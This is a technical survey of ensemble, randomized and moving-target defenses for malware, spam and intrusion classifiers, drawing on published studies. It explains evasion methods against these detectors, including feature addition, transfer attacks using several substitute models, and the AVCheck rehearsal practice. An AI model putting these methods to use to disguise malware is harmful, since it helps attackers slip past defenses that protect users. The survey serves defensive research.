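# Ensembles, randomization and moving-target defenses for security classifiers

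## Security classifiers and why a fixed target helps the attacker

A security classifier is a model that labels files, messages, programs or network traffic as malicious or benign. Spam filters, antivirus scanners and intrusion detection systems use these classifiers. Developers train the model on labeled examples, and it can then recognize malicious samples that nobody has catalogued, which a list of known signatures cannot do. Malware and spam writers respond with evasion attacks, in which they change a sample until the classifier labels it benign while keeping the sample's function.

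Traditionally, a security classifier is a single trained model that gives the same answer to the same file every time. Several types of defense try to deny attackers that fixed target. Some combine the verdicts of several models (an ensemble, or multiple-classifier system). Others keep part of the detector secret, pick a model at random for each decision, or replace the models over time. Most of the benefit their designers claim depends on whether different models fail on different samples.

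### From a program to a verdict

Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, is a convenient example because its arithmetic is simple. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Drebin doesn't run the app but reads its compiled code and its manifest, where the app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Each thing Drebin can find there is a feature, such as the permission to send text messages, a call to the function that returns the phone's identifier, or a particular network address. The app is then represented as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent. In the Drebin experiments of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the list has around a million entries, nearly all of them zero.

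A linear model then scores the list. Training gives every feature a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points towards a benign app, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The detector labels an app as malware if its score is zero or more, but that threshold is arbitrary. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer benign apps but misses more malware, so an evasion rate means little without the false positive rate. For that reason, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of benign apps, then measures the share of altered malware that passes as benign.

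Here is a toy version with five features and invented weights.

| Feature | Weight | Original app | Altered app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Call that reads the phone's identifier | +0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Call that reads the subscriber's identifier | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address common in benign apps | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission common in benign apps | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
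| Constant | −1.0 | | |
| Score | | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Verdict | | malware | benign |

### Evasion, and keeping the sample alive

The attacker in the last column only added a web address and a permission that the app never uses, so the app still sends its text messages and reads the phone's identifier. Adding features is usually safe. Demontis and colleagues, for example, show how to plant a web address in a method that no other part of the program calls. Removing features is riskier, because an app without its permissions loses the functions that need them, and a careless edit to the compiled code can make Android shut the app down.

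Rashid and Such, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, define the attacker's goal by three conditions: the detector labels the original malicious, it labels the altered version benign, and both versions pass the same check of their function. The last condition distinguishes attacks on malware detectors from the better-known attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four more detailed requirements. A tool must be able to make the edits, and the malicious behavior must survive them. The result should look plausible to an analyst and withstand cleaning steps that don't use machine learning, such as a scan that strips out unused permissions, which would undo half of the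 toy attack above.

The classifier takes a list of features as input, but the attacker has to deliver a program, and there is no general way to turn an altered list back into a working program. Code inserted to add one feature tends to add others. Many experiments avoid this problem by editing only the list and undoing any edit that the rules of the file format forbid. Rashid and Such do this, and describe it as a lower bound on preserving function.

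Even so, evasion is not rare. If a few features carry most of the weight in a classifier, an attacker can evade it with a few edits. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a hardened Drebin with a cap on every weight, which forces an attacker to change more of the app. Pierazzi and colleagues then evaded both the original and the hardened version by transplanting code from benign apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app on average.

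### What the attacker knows

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system and can, in effect, read the weight column of the table. Demontis and colleagues treat this as a worst case that sets an upper bound on the damage. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's verdicts. Gray-box attackers fall in between. In Rashid and Such's experiments, a gray-box attacker has the training data and knows what the features are, but doesn't know the model. Such an attacker can still make a fair guess at the missing weights by counting which features appear most often in benign apps.

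Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, list in finer detail what an attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives. They advise designers to assume as little secrecy as is realistic.

An attacker can know the defense without knowing the model. For example, they may know that a detector takes a vote among five models without having seen any of them. An attack designed with the defense in mind is called an adaptive attack. NIST wants new defenses tested against strong adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defenses that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against better ones.

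Attackers who don't have the model can use a transfer attack. They train a substitute model, alter a sample until it evades the substitute, and send the result to the real target, hoping that both models share the same weakness. If they have the training data, they can train the substitute on it directly. Otherwise, they submit their own files to the target and use its verdicts as labels. NIST cites researchers who used such a substitute to get past Proofpoint's email protection.

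A query attack needs no substitute model. The attacker submits an altered sample and uses the verdict to choose the next change. According to NIST, recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. But most of them come from image recognition, and Rashid and Such point out that they suit malware poorly because a program either calls a function or does not. Their own attack copies features from benign programs into the malicious one until the verdict changes or the query allowance runs out. The black-box attacker copies features at random, while the gray-box attacker starts with those most common in benign software.

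### Rehearsing against a fixed target

In May 2025 police in several countries seized four domains that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, sold tools for disguising malware and for checking it against antivirus products. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute about one such checking service, describes how criminals disguise malware, test it on AVCheck or a similar site, and release it only once nothing detects it. This works because the scanner on the victim's machine can be expected to give the same result as the copy on the testing site.

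Evasion in practice is cruder than the attacks in most research papers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. A fixed classifier helps attackers who work by trial and error as well as those who use mathematical methods.

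Gmail provides an example of the mathematical kind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a model that recognizes file types. Gmail used it to route attachments to specialized malware scanners, such as one for PDFs. Google had released Magika as open source with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone who downloaded it had white-box access to the production model. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file. By changing at most 13 of them, in places that the file format ignores, the researchers made it misidentify 90% of their test files across seven common formats. That figure covers only Magika's file-type predictions, not the final malware verdict. To test the whole pipeline, they sent a single malicious PDF, with its file extension removed, from one of their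 accounts to another, and it arrived.

Google's remedy was to replace the public model in production with a version that scrambles its input with a secret key before classifying it. Nasr and colleagues compare this kind of secret to encryption keys and to address space layout randomization, which loads a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that diversity makes biological systems robust and that computers have very little of it. They proposed randomizing programs in ways that leave their specified behavior unchanged. A decade later, the US Air Force was restricting its desktop purchases to nearly identical software. Birman and Schneider, in *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, reported that this worried security experts, who feared that one attack would work on every machine. The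 idea of diversity across machines led to the idea of changing a system over time. Zhuang (2015), in a dissertation on moving-target defense, identifies time as the advantage that a static system gives its attacker. NIST's glossary describes *moving target defense* as controlled change that raises uncertainty, shortens the attacker's window of opportunity and makes probing take more effort.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because shuffling a program's memory layout doesn't change its results for legitimate users, but changing the classifier will change some verdicts, including some on benign files.

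### Four defenses and one test

Writers on the subject use "ensemble", "randomized" and "moving target" loosely, and can easily quote a result about one defense as if it were about another. We can tell the defenses apart by checking whether a file gets the same verdict on a second try, a month later, and at another site that runs the same product.

| Defense | Second try today | Next month | Another site |
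|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ensemble | Same | Same | Same |
| Keyed detector | Same | Same | Can differ, if the sites hold different keys |
| Randomized classifier | Can differ | Can differ, at today's odds | Can differ, at the same odds |
| Moving-target defense | Usually the same until the next change | Can differ | Can differ, if the sites change separately |

The table ignores routine updates, which occasionally change the verdicts of any product. "Can differ" applies only to files on which the models disagree. If every model in the pool classifies a file as benign, the file gets through on every try, in every month and at every site.

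A fixed ensemble runs several models and combines their outputs by a rule that doesn't change. The rule can be a majority vote, which picks the most common label, or a veto vote, which flags a file if any model labels it malicious. To an outsider, the ensemble behaves like one large model, and a file that passes once will keep passing.

A keyed detector depends on a secret key drawn once, at set-up. The key might select the features or, as at Gmail, scramble the input. The detector's verdicts are as consistent as those of a fixed ensemble, but an attacker without the key cannot build a copy of the detector to test attacks on.

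A randomized classifier makes a new random choice for every decision. MTDeep, one of the systems that Rashid and Such tested, can pick a model for each query using probabilities from a game-theoretic calculation. A verdict on one attempt, whether benign or malicious, therefore does not guarantee the same verdict on the next.

A moving-target defense changes its models, or how it chooses among them, while running, so what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Morphence, another of the tested systems, generates new models after a set number of queries.

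Papers do not always use these terms as defined here. Rashid and Such count MTDeep as a moving-target defense, although it chooses from a fixed set of models with fixed probabilities and so does not move in the sense used here. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses the term for a pool of neural networks whose decisions the detector combines, which would be a fixed ensemble if the pool never changed. The categories also overlap, since a keyed detector whose operator replaces the key every month is also a moving-target defense.

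### The defender's argument

The case for all four defenses rests on the same premises, though each defense leans on them differently.

1. Attackers exploit a stable target. They study a detector or rehearse against it, and the effort pays because the detector they face later gives the same verdicts. The power-grid paper puts it in these terms: attackers probe a fixed model again and again to learn its decision function, so the defender should keep altering that function.
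2. Different models fail on different samples. When a malicious file slips past one model, another should have a good chance of catching it. Without this, five models amount to one model at five times the price. They vote unanimously for the wrong label, a random draw among them changes nothing, and next month's replacement misses what this month's model missed.
3. Attackers cannot learn or satisfy all the models. Secrecy and frequent change are meant to stop the learning. But an attacker who can make one file that evades every model at once has no need to know which of them will answer. The defender hopes that an edit which lowers one model's score will raise another's, and that the edits needed to please them all will break the program first.
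4. The defender can afford to run them. Several models need more computing time and more retraining than one. They can also raise more false alarms, since under a veto vote a benign file gets flagged whenever any single member is wrong. And if verdicts vary from one try to the next, somebody has to explain to a customer why the same attachment went through on Monday and bounced on Tuesday.

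## Combining several classifiers by vote

A majority vote flags a file if more than half of the ensemble's members label it malicious. A veto vote flags it if at least one member does, and a unanimous vote flags it only if every member does. The unanimous vote suits an operator who would rather miss some malware than block legitimate files.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three detectors examine a batch of altered malware, and 30% of the batch evades each of them. What a vote achieves depends on whether it is the same 30% each time. If the failures are independent, a sample that has evaded one detector is no more likely than any other to evade the next. The share that evades all three, and so passes a veto vote, is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A sample passes a majority vote if it evades at least two of the three:

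3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

If the same samples evade all three detectors, 30% pass under any rule, and the second and third detectors add nothing.

A veto vote increases false positives. If each of three detectors wrongly flags 1% of benign files, and these errors are independent too, the vote wrongly flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

| Rule | Altered malware that passes, independent failures | Altered malware that passes, identical failures | Benign files flagged, independent errors | Benign files flagged, identical errors |
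|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 21.6% | 30% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Veto | 2.7% | 30% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Unanimous | 65.7% | 30% | 0.0001% | 1% |

Even if the detectors fail independently, a majority vote of three only cuts evasion from 30% to 21.6%, and two more detectors of the same quality would bring it down to 16.3%. The majority vote also helps only if its members are right more often than wrong. If an attack evades each detector 60% of the time, 64.8% of the samples pass the majority vote, which is worse than using one detector. A veto vote would still limit this to 21.6%.

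A majority vote can miss more samples when its detectors fail on partly different samples than when they all fail on the same ones. Suppose 15% of the samples evade the first and second detectors, another 15% the first and third, and another 15% the second and third. Each detector still misses 30%, but 45% of the samples pass the majority vote and none pass the veto. Predicting how well the ensemble will do therefore requires measuring which samples the detectors miss together, not just how many each one misses.

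### Making the members differ

Training the same algorithm five times on the same data tends to produce five nearly identical classifiers. Bagging avoids this by giving each member its own random sample of the training examples, usually drawn with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The random subspace method, or feature bagging, instead gives each member a random subset of the features. A random forest, a popular ensemble of decision trees, combines the two ideas by training each tree on a random sample of the data and considering only a small random subset of the features at each split.

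With linear models like Drebin's, these methods can help by spreading weight more evenly across features, which has little to do with voting. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, it is itself a linear model, and its weight for each feature is the average of the members' weights, counting zero for a member that doesn't have the feature. The ensemble is therefore no more complex than a single model. Training a single model can put most of the weight on the feature that separates the classes best and leave little for others that carry nearly the same information. A member without that feature has to rely on the others, so averaging can give them more weight in the ensemble.

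The following example uses invented weights. A malicious email has three suspicious features, and each classifier in the ensemble uses two of them.

| | Single model | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | none | 1.37 |
| Weight of B | 0.4 | 0.5 | none | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Weight of C | 0.1 | none | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
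| Score of the email | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.53 |
| Score without A | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

A spammer who removes feature A evades the single model, but must also remove B or C to evade the average. Counting votes would lose this advantage, because two of the three members label the email benign once A is gone. The hardened version of Drebin caps every weight, which is a more direct way to make attackers change more features.

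This may not hold for real training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, tested whether bagging and random subspaces produce more even weights, and so more robust filters, on a spam-filtering task with several kinds of linear classifier. Their journal article from the same year, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, extended the work and concluded only that the results give "some hints on the potential usefulness" of ensembles against an adversary.

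### Splitting a spam filter

The same three researchers had already tried a veto vote on a real filter. SpamAssassin, an open-source program, runs several hundred small tests on each email, adds up the points for the tests that fire, and by default treats a total above five as spam. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, used the outcomes of about 540 of these tests as features. They compared one linear model that used all the features with two ensembles that divided them among their linear members. One ensemble had two linear members and the other ten, and both also included SpamAssassin's text classifier, which judges the wording of the email. They chose a veto vote because averaging would have produced another single linear model.

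A spammer gets past the single model by switching off the features with the largest weights until the score drops below the threshold. The veto vote forces the spammer to do this separately for every member that flags the email. The researchers measured the difficulty of evasion as the smallest number of features that a fully informed spammer must switch off, averaged over the spam. They assumed that every feature takes equal effort to switch off, and did not rewrite actual emails.

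When the spammer could switch off one feature, the single model missed about 70% of the spam, while the two ensembles missed between 35% and 45%. Evading an ensemble took up to twice as many changes as evading the single model. But without an attack, the single model caught more spam and flagged fewer legitimate emails, a difference Biggio and colleagues call slight. It did two to three times better on their combined measure, which weights the false positive rate a hundred times as heavily as the rate of missed spam. The single model had this advantage even though they trained the ensemble's members with a tenfold heavier penalty for false positives and discarded any split of the features that wrongly flagged more than 1% of legitimate training emails.

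Their other experiment imitated how developers add tests to such filters in response to new tricks. The filter started with 119 tests and grew by 100 at a time to 619. After each addition, a simulated spammer worked out the easiest way past the new version. The filter gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for each missed spam, and lost ten for each legitimate email it blocked.

More tests generally helped, even against a spammer who had adapted to the latest version, although going from 419 to 519 tests brought no gain when there was no attack. With the larger sets, spammers who had prepared for the previous version did worse than if they had not modified their emails. This result partly reflects how Biggio and colleagues defined the spammer's costs. They set the cost of evasion equal to the number of points by which an email exceeds the threshold, so any new test that adds points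 to spam raises that cost by definition, even though a real spammer might disable five tests with one edit.

### Learning what normal looks like

Intrusion detectors often have few examples of attacks to learn from. A one-class model avoids this problem by learning only from normal traffic and flagging whatever doesn't fit. PAYL, one such detector, counts how often each byte value occurs in the payload of each network packet, meaning the data it carries. Another version counts pairs of neighboring bytes. Attackers can defeat both with a polymorphic blending attack, which re-encodes a malicious payload so that its counts resemble those of normal traffic.

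In 2006, Perdisci, Gu and Lee proposed a majority vote of eleven one-class models in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*. The first model uses counts of neighboring byte pairs, the second uses counts of pairs with one byte between them, and so on up to a gap of ten. The idea was that an attacker who had copied the normal pattern of neighboring bytes would still get the wider gaps wrong. Each model is a one-class version of the support vector machine (SVM), a common algorithm for drawing a boundary between two classes. The one-class version draws a boundary around the normal training samples and leaves a chosen fraction of them outside, in case some are not normal.

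They trained the models on one day of web requests to a university department's server and used four more days, about 1.3 million packets, to measure false positives. One of their 18 attacks was a blending attack tailored to the pair-counting version of PAYL. The single-byte version of PAYL detected that attack only at a false positive rate of 4% or more, and the pair-counting version missed it even at 11%. The ensemble detected the other 17 attacks at a false positive rate below 0.004%, and all 18 at just under 0.5%.

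But nobody had designed the blending attack to evade the ensemble. Perdisci and colleagues calculated that an attacker could evade it by imitating the normal distribution of seven-byte sequences. They expected this to be much harder but did not try it. Ariu and Giacinto (2009) tested more advanced blending attacks in a follow-up, *McPAD*, and reported that a similar ensemble kept a relatively high detection rate "in some cases".

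The vote itself also added little accuracy. Perdisci and colleagues scored each detector by its detection rate averaged over false positive rates up to 10%, with a maximum of 1. Their best ensemble scored 0.989, while its best type of member scored 0.9875 on its own. When they built the eleven members with PAYL's simpler method, which measures how far a packet's counts lie from the normal averages, the best ensemble scored 0.976, below the best single model's 0.9965. They suggest that these members were not diverse enough and made the same errors, even though each used different pairs of bytes.

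That single model also beat every SVM ensemble. Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because, they argued, an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to a single model. They may well be right, but their experiment is better evidence of the ensemble's accuracy than of its resistance to an informed attacker.

One-class models can also make up for a weakness of ordinary two-class models. A two-class model draws a boundary between benign and malicious training samples and labels everything on the benign side as benign, including combinations of features that no benign file has ever had. Attackers can modify their samples to have such combinations. A one-class model trained on benign files draws a tighter boundary around those files but makes more mistakes on ordinary samples.

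Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) combined the two approaches in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*. Their system has a two-class model, a one-class model of benign samples and a one-class model of malicious samples. A fourth model takes the three scores as input, learns what they look like for benign samples and flags anything else. The researchers tested the system on spam and malicious PDFs, against an attacker who optimized each sample to evade the whole combination. In one version of the test, the attacker knew the system completely, and in another the attacker had only a substitute trained on a smaller dataset.

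Without an attack, the combination was about as accurate as the two-class model on spam and slightly less accurate on PDFs. As the attacker changed more words or added more PDF keywords, the combination's detection rate fell more slowly than the two-class model's. This is better evidence than a test with attack samples made for another model, because the attacker targeted the combination. *Improving the security of image manipulation detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2020) later confirmed the security gain for detecting edited images, with a negligible loss when there was no attack. It also reported that the one-class models were difficult to train.

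### A vote among unlike detectors

Ensembles can also combine detectors that have very little in common. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines the votes of three such detectors on Windows programs. The first, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The second is a random forest that uses summary features, such as the distribution of byte values and the text strings in the file. The third, ssdeep, computes a short fingerprint from successive chunks of a file and looks for similar fingerprints in a database of known files, which involves no learning.

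The attack rewrites a program's compiled code without changing what the program does. For example, it moves instructions to a new part of the file and adds instructions that have no effect. It keeps the changes that lower the target detector's confidence. Salman and colleagues targeted one detector at a time, then ran all three on the modified programs. The table shows the share of 606 malicious programs that each detector or voting rule missed.

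| | Unaltered | Altered to evade MalConv | Altered to evade the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv alone | 24.3% | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Random forest alone | 27.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% |
| ssdeep alone | 0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote | 5.6% | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Veto vote | 0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unanimous vote | 45.9% | 76.2% | 46.7% |

The majority vote missed about as many attacks as it would if the three detectors failed independently. Combining their separate miss rates with the method from the start of this section gives predicted miss rates of 24.4% for the attack on MalConv and 5.2% for the attack on the random forest, very close to the measured 23.6% and 5.3%. The veto vote missed almost nothing, but it also flagged 40 of the 101 benign programs before anyone altered them.

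The table leaves out a third attack, aimed at ssdeep, because its published results contradict each other. In that attack, ssdeep alone caught 10.4% of the malware, but the unanimous vote, which flags a file only if ssdeep also flags it, supposedly caught 48.2%.

The good results need a large qualification, because ssdeep's database contained the fingerprints of the original versions of the test files. This guaranteed ssdeep a perfect score on unaltered malware, so it only had to recognize edited copies. The setup is realistic for a new variant of known malware. But ssdeep would usually find no match for a program that nobody has catalogued, and a majority vote would need both of the other detectors to catch it.

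The attacker also never targeted the vote. Someone who knows that three detectors will vote can keep editing a file until two of them no longer flag it. Salman and colleagues leave an attack on the majority to future work, but expect that it would need larger edits, which would make the file easier to detect.

Their evidence for this is mixed. They trained a model to tell altered programs from originals and tested it on files that the attack had changed to evade ssdeep. It was right 97.5% of the time for the 20 most changed files and their originals, but only 52.5% of the time, close to guessing, for the 20 least changed. However, a similar model recognized more than 99% of the files altered to evade MalConv, even though most of them differed from the original by less than 10%. The kind of edit seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

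Salman and colleagues also submitted the programs to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. Fewer products detected the malware after the changes, but nearly every sample was still detected by at least half of them. Again, the attack had not been designed to evade those particular products.

### Disagreement as a warning

A majority vote discards the margin. A random forest of 1,000 trees gives the same verdict when its trees split 510 to 490 as when they all agree. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) proposed using such a close split as a sign that somebody may be trying to evade the detector.

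They worked with PDFrate, a public detector of malicious PDFs. It uses 202 features of a document's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects, and gives each document a score equal to the share of trees that vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou call a document benign if the score is 25% or less and malicious if it is 75% or more. Anything in between gets a third verdict, "uncertain". If v is the share of votes for either class, they define the agreement of the ensemble as

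A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

which is 1 when all the trees agree and 0 when they split evenly. A document with 60% of the votes has an agreement of 0.2, well below the usual cutoff of 0.5. Operators can lower the cutoff if they want fewer uncertain verdicts.

Trees trained on different samples and features should agree about documents similar to those in the training data, but they extrapolate differently to less similar documents. Malware that an attacker has partly disguised is often in this second group, because it resembles neither the known malware nor the known benign files.

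Smutz and Stavrou tested the idea on nine attack scenarios from earlier studies, with 100 malicious documents in each. Six came from Mimicus, a tool that adds decoy markers to a malicious PDF in a place that PDF readers ignore. In these six, the attacker always knows PDFrate's features and sometimes also knows its algorithm or training data. Two of the six use the gradient of a substitute SVM to find the changes that lower its score fastest. The other three scenarios instead hide malicious content inside a benign PDF. The results are for the version of PDFrate trained on a public set of 10,000 documents.

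| Attack | Would pass a plain majority vote | Still called benign | Uncertain | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, features known | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Decoys, features and algorithm known | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Decoys, features and training data known | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Decoys, all three known | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features known | 99 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features and training data known | 99 | 4 | 95 | 1 |
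| Hidden program | 99 | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Hidden PDF | 100 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden JavaScript | 97 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

The plain vote was nearly useless here, but the third verdict caught most of the documents in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, most still passed as benign. A second version of PDFrate, trained on more than 100,000 documents, did much better against two of the hiding attacks, letting through none of the hidden programs or hidden JavaScript, but it still classified 81 of the 100 hidden PDFs as benign. The attackers had put the malicious PDF in a compressed part of the outer document, which PDFrate doesn't unpack, so its contents never reached the trees. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file and tested it separately, both versions detected it easily.

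An "uncertain" verdict counts as a detection only if somebody then examines the file, so the number of such files matters. Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a real network, of which 273 were malicious. According to their detailed results, the version with more training data was uncertain about 455 benign documents (0.456%), although their conclusion gives 0.2%. All the uncertain documents were benign, since this version classified all 273 malicious documents as malicious. Lowering the agreement cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the uncertain share to 0.256%, but the share of documents from one decoy attack that passed as benign rose from 7% to 12%.

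Examining the uncertain files also produces good training data. From a separate batch of 10,000 documents, Smutz and Stavrou took the 200 that the smaller version had classified as uncertain or malicious, labeled them correctly and retrained the model. This improved it about as much as adding all 10,000.

The method creates more work for analysts when the underlying detector is less accurate. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest from Drebin's data on Android apps and tested it on malware families they had left out of the training set. On average, it labeled 8% of a new family malicious and another 75% uncertain, while Drebin's original linear model detected 51%. But the forest was also uncertain about 4.5% of benign apps, ten times the rate for PDFs. An app store that had to send one benign app in 22 to an analyst would probably stop using the system.

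To find out what makes disagreement among classifiers informative, Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs to classify PDFs and varied how much training data and how many features each member received. They then tested the ensembles on 200 documents from the two gradient attacks. When every member used all the features, the ensembles caught none of these documents, even counting "uncertain" as a catch, whether each member had 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data. Giving each member a random subset of the features worked far better, within limits.

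| Share of features given to each member | Benign documents handled correctly | Gradient attack caught, features known | Gradient attack caught, features and training data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| 7.5% | 41 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 10% | 93 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| 12.5% | 94 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

They concluded that feature bagging was the most important ingredient. They argue that an attacker can fool one model by imitating benign documents on some of the features, but has to imitate them on nearly all the features to fool many models that each use a small, different subset. The useful range of subset sizes is narrow. When each model used 5% of the features, the ensemble could hardly recognize a benign document, and at 12.5% the protection was gone. Mimicus had also computed these attack documents against a single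 SVM, so the experiment didn't test the ensemble against an attack on all 100 members.

### Aiming for agreement

An attacker who knows about the "uncertain" verdict can keep changing the document until the trees agree that it is benign. Against PDFrate, at least three quarters of the trees must vote benign, instead of just over half. Smutz and Stavrou accept that their method cannot detect imitation this good. The decoy attack with full knowledge got 33 out of 100 documents through, though it was not designed to avoid disagreement among the trees. PDFrate's website also publishes the exact score, which lets an attacker check whether each change helped. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that detectors in real use should hide the score.

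A later method for ensembles of trees examines how each tree reached its vote. A decision tree puts a sample through a series of questions that ends at a leaf, which determines the tree's output. Many leaves can give the same label, so two samples that every tree labels benign may have reached quite different sets of leaves. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) lists the leaf that a sample reaches in each tree and compares this list with those of correctly classified training samples. The warning score is the number of trees in which the sample's leaf differs from that of its closest match. An altered file that every tree labels benign can therefore still get a high score if normal files don't produce its combination of leaves.

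Searching through all the training samples is too slow for the internal network of a car, which can carry almost 9,000 messages a second. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani replaced the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it on the leaf lists of normal samples, so it reproduces unfamiliar lists badly, and a large error serves as the warning. This was 85 to 563 times faster than the method of Devos and colleagues, with the same detection accuracy.

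The attacker in Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's threat model knows the type of detector the car uses and the features it relies on, trains a substitute on traffic collected from a compromised component, and tries to change the detector's verdict. An attacker who also knew about the leaf check would have to find a malicious message that gets the right votes through familiar leaves, which is a stricter version of the imitation that defeats PDFrate.

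## Why one altered sample can fool many models

The share of altered files that gets past two detectors is a product of two numbers:

share that evades both = share that evades the first × share of those that also evade the second

The last factor equals the second detector's usual miss rate if the detectors fail independently, and 1 if every file that fools the first also fools the second. Transferability is the tendency of a sample altered to evade one model to evade others too.

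The factor depends on the attacker as well as on the detectors. A malware writer who tests only against the first detector may not change the second one's verdict. One who tests against both will release only files that pass both, and for those files the factor is 1, however different the detectors are. The premise that different models fail on different samples therefore needs testing on samples designed to evade the whole ensemble.

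### What the models have in common

Detectors learn from overlapping data. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, for example, Li and Li (2020) labeled Android apps by sending them to VirusTotal. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. Any model trained on such labels, whether a random forest or a neural network, inherits the scanners' oversights.

Detectors also tend to use the same features. Many Android detectors use Drebin's list of permissions, function calls and addresses, so an attacker who adds one permission to an app changes the input to all of them.

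The overlap between models that is hardest to remove comes from the task itself. Benign software has traits that most malware lacks, and a model that didn't use them would be less accurate. Every competent model therefore counts these traits as evidence that a file is benign, and an attacker can copy them into malware.

Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) exploited this on Windows in *Learning to Look Benign*. Windows programs carry a table of the operating-system functions they import, and anyone can add entries to it without changing the program's code. The attack targeted an ensemble that takes a weighted average of four classifiers' probabilities. A random forest and a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) read the imports directly, while a second pair of the same types reads a summary of 128 numbers that a neural network computes from the imports. The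 researchers trained another network to choose which imports to add, using an imitation of the whole ensemble as its target, so the attack was adaptive.

The ensemble detected 87.5% of the malware before the attack and 30% after the attacker added 20 imports to each file. The ensemble assigned 99% of the files that evaded it to the category of benign software that the attack targeted, such as office tools or multimedia programs. Adding the category's most common imports or random ones worked less well. The researchers also altered real files and submitted them to VirusTotal, where the number of engines flagging a file fell by 54.5% on average, although the attack was not designed for those engines. However, the imitation was trained on the ensemble's exact probabilities for every training file, which is more feedback than a commercial product gives.

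### Attacking several substitutes at once

An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute model, but the substitute will have its own quirks. Suppose four models each give a malicious file a score of 0.8 and flag any file that scores zero or above. The attacker can make two additions to the file. The invented numbers below show how much each addition lowers each model's score.

| Addition | Substitute 1 | Substitute 2 | Substitute 3 | Average of substitutes | Target |
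|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

An attacker who has only the first substitute picks A and B, which lower that substitute's score by 1.7. A and B lower the target's score by only 0.1, so the target still flags the file. An attacker who has all three substitutes picks C and D because they have the best averages. The file then scores below zero on all three substitutes and on the target.

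A and B work only because of accidents in one training run. Averaging over several substitute models cancels these accidents and leaves the changes that work across the models. Defenders' ensembles are often more accurate than their individual members for the same reason.

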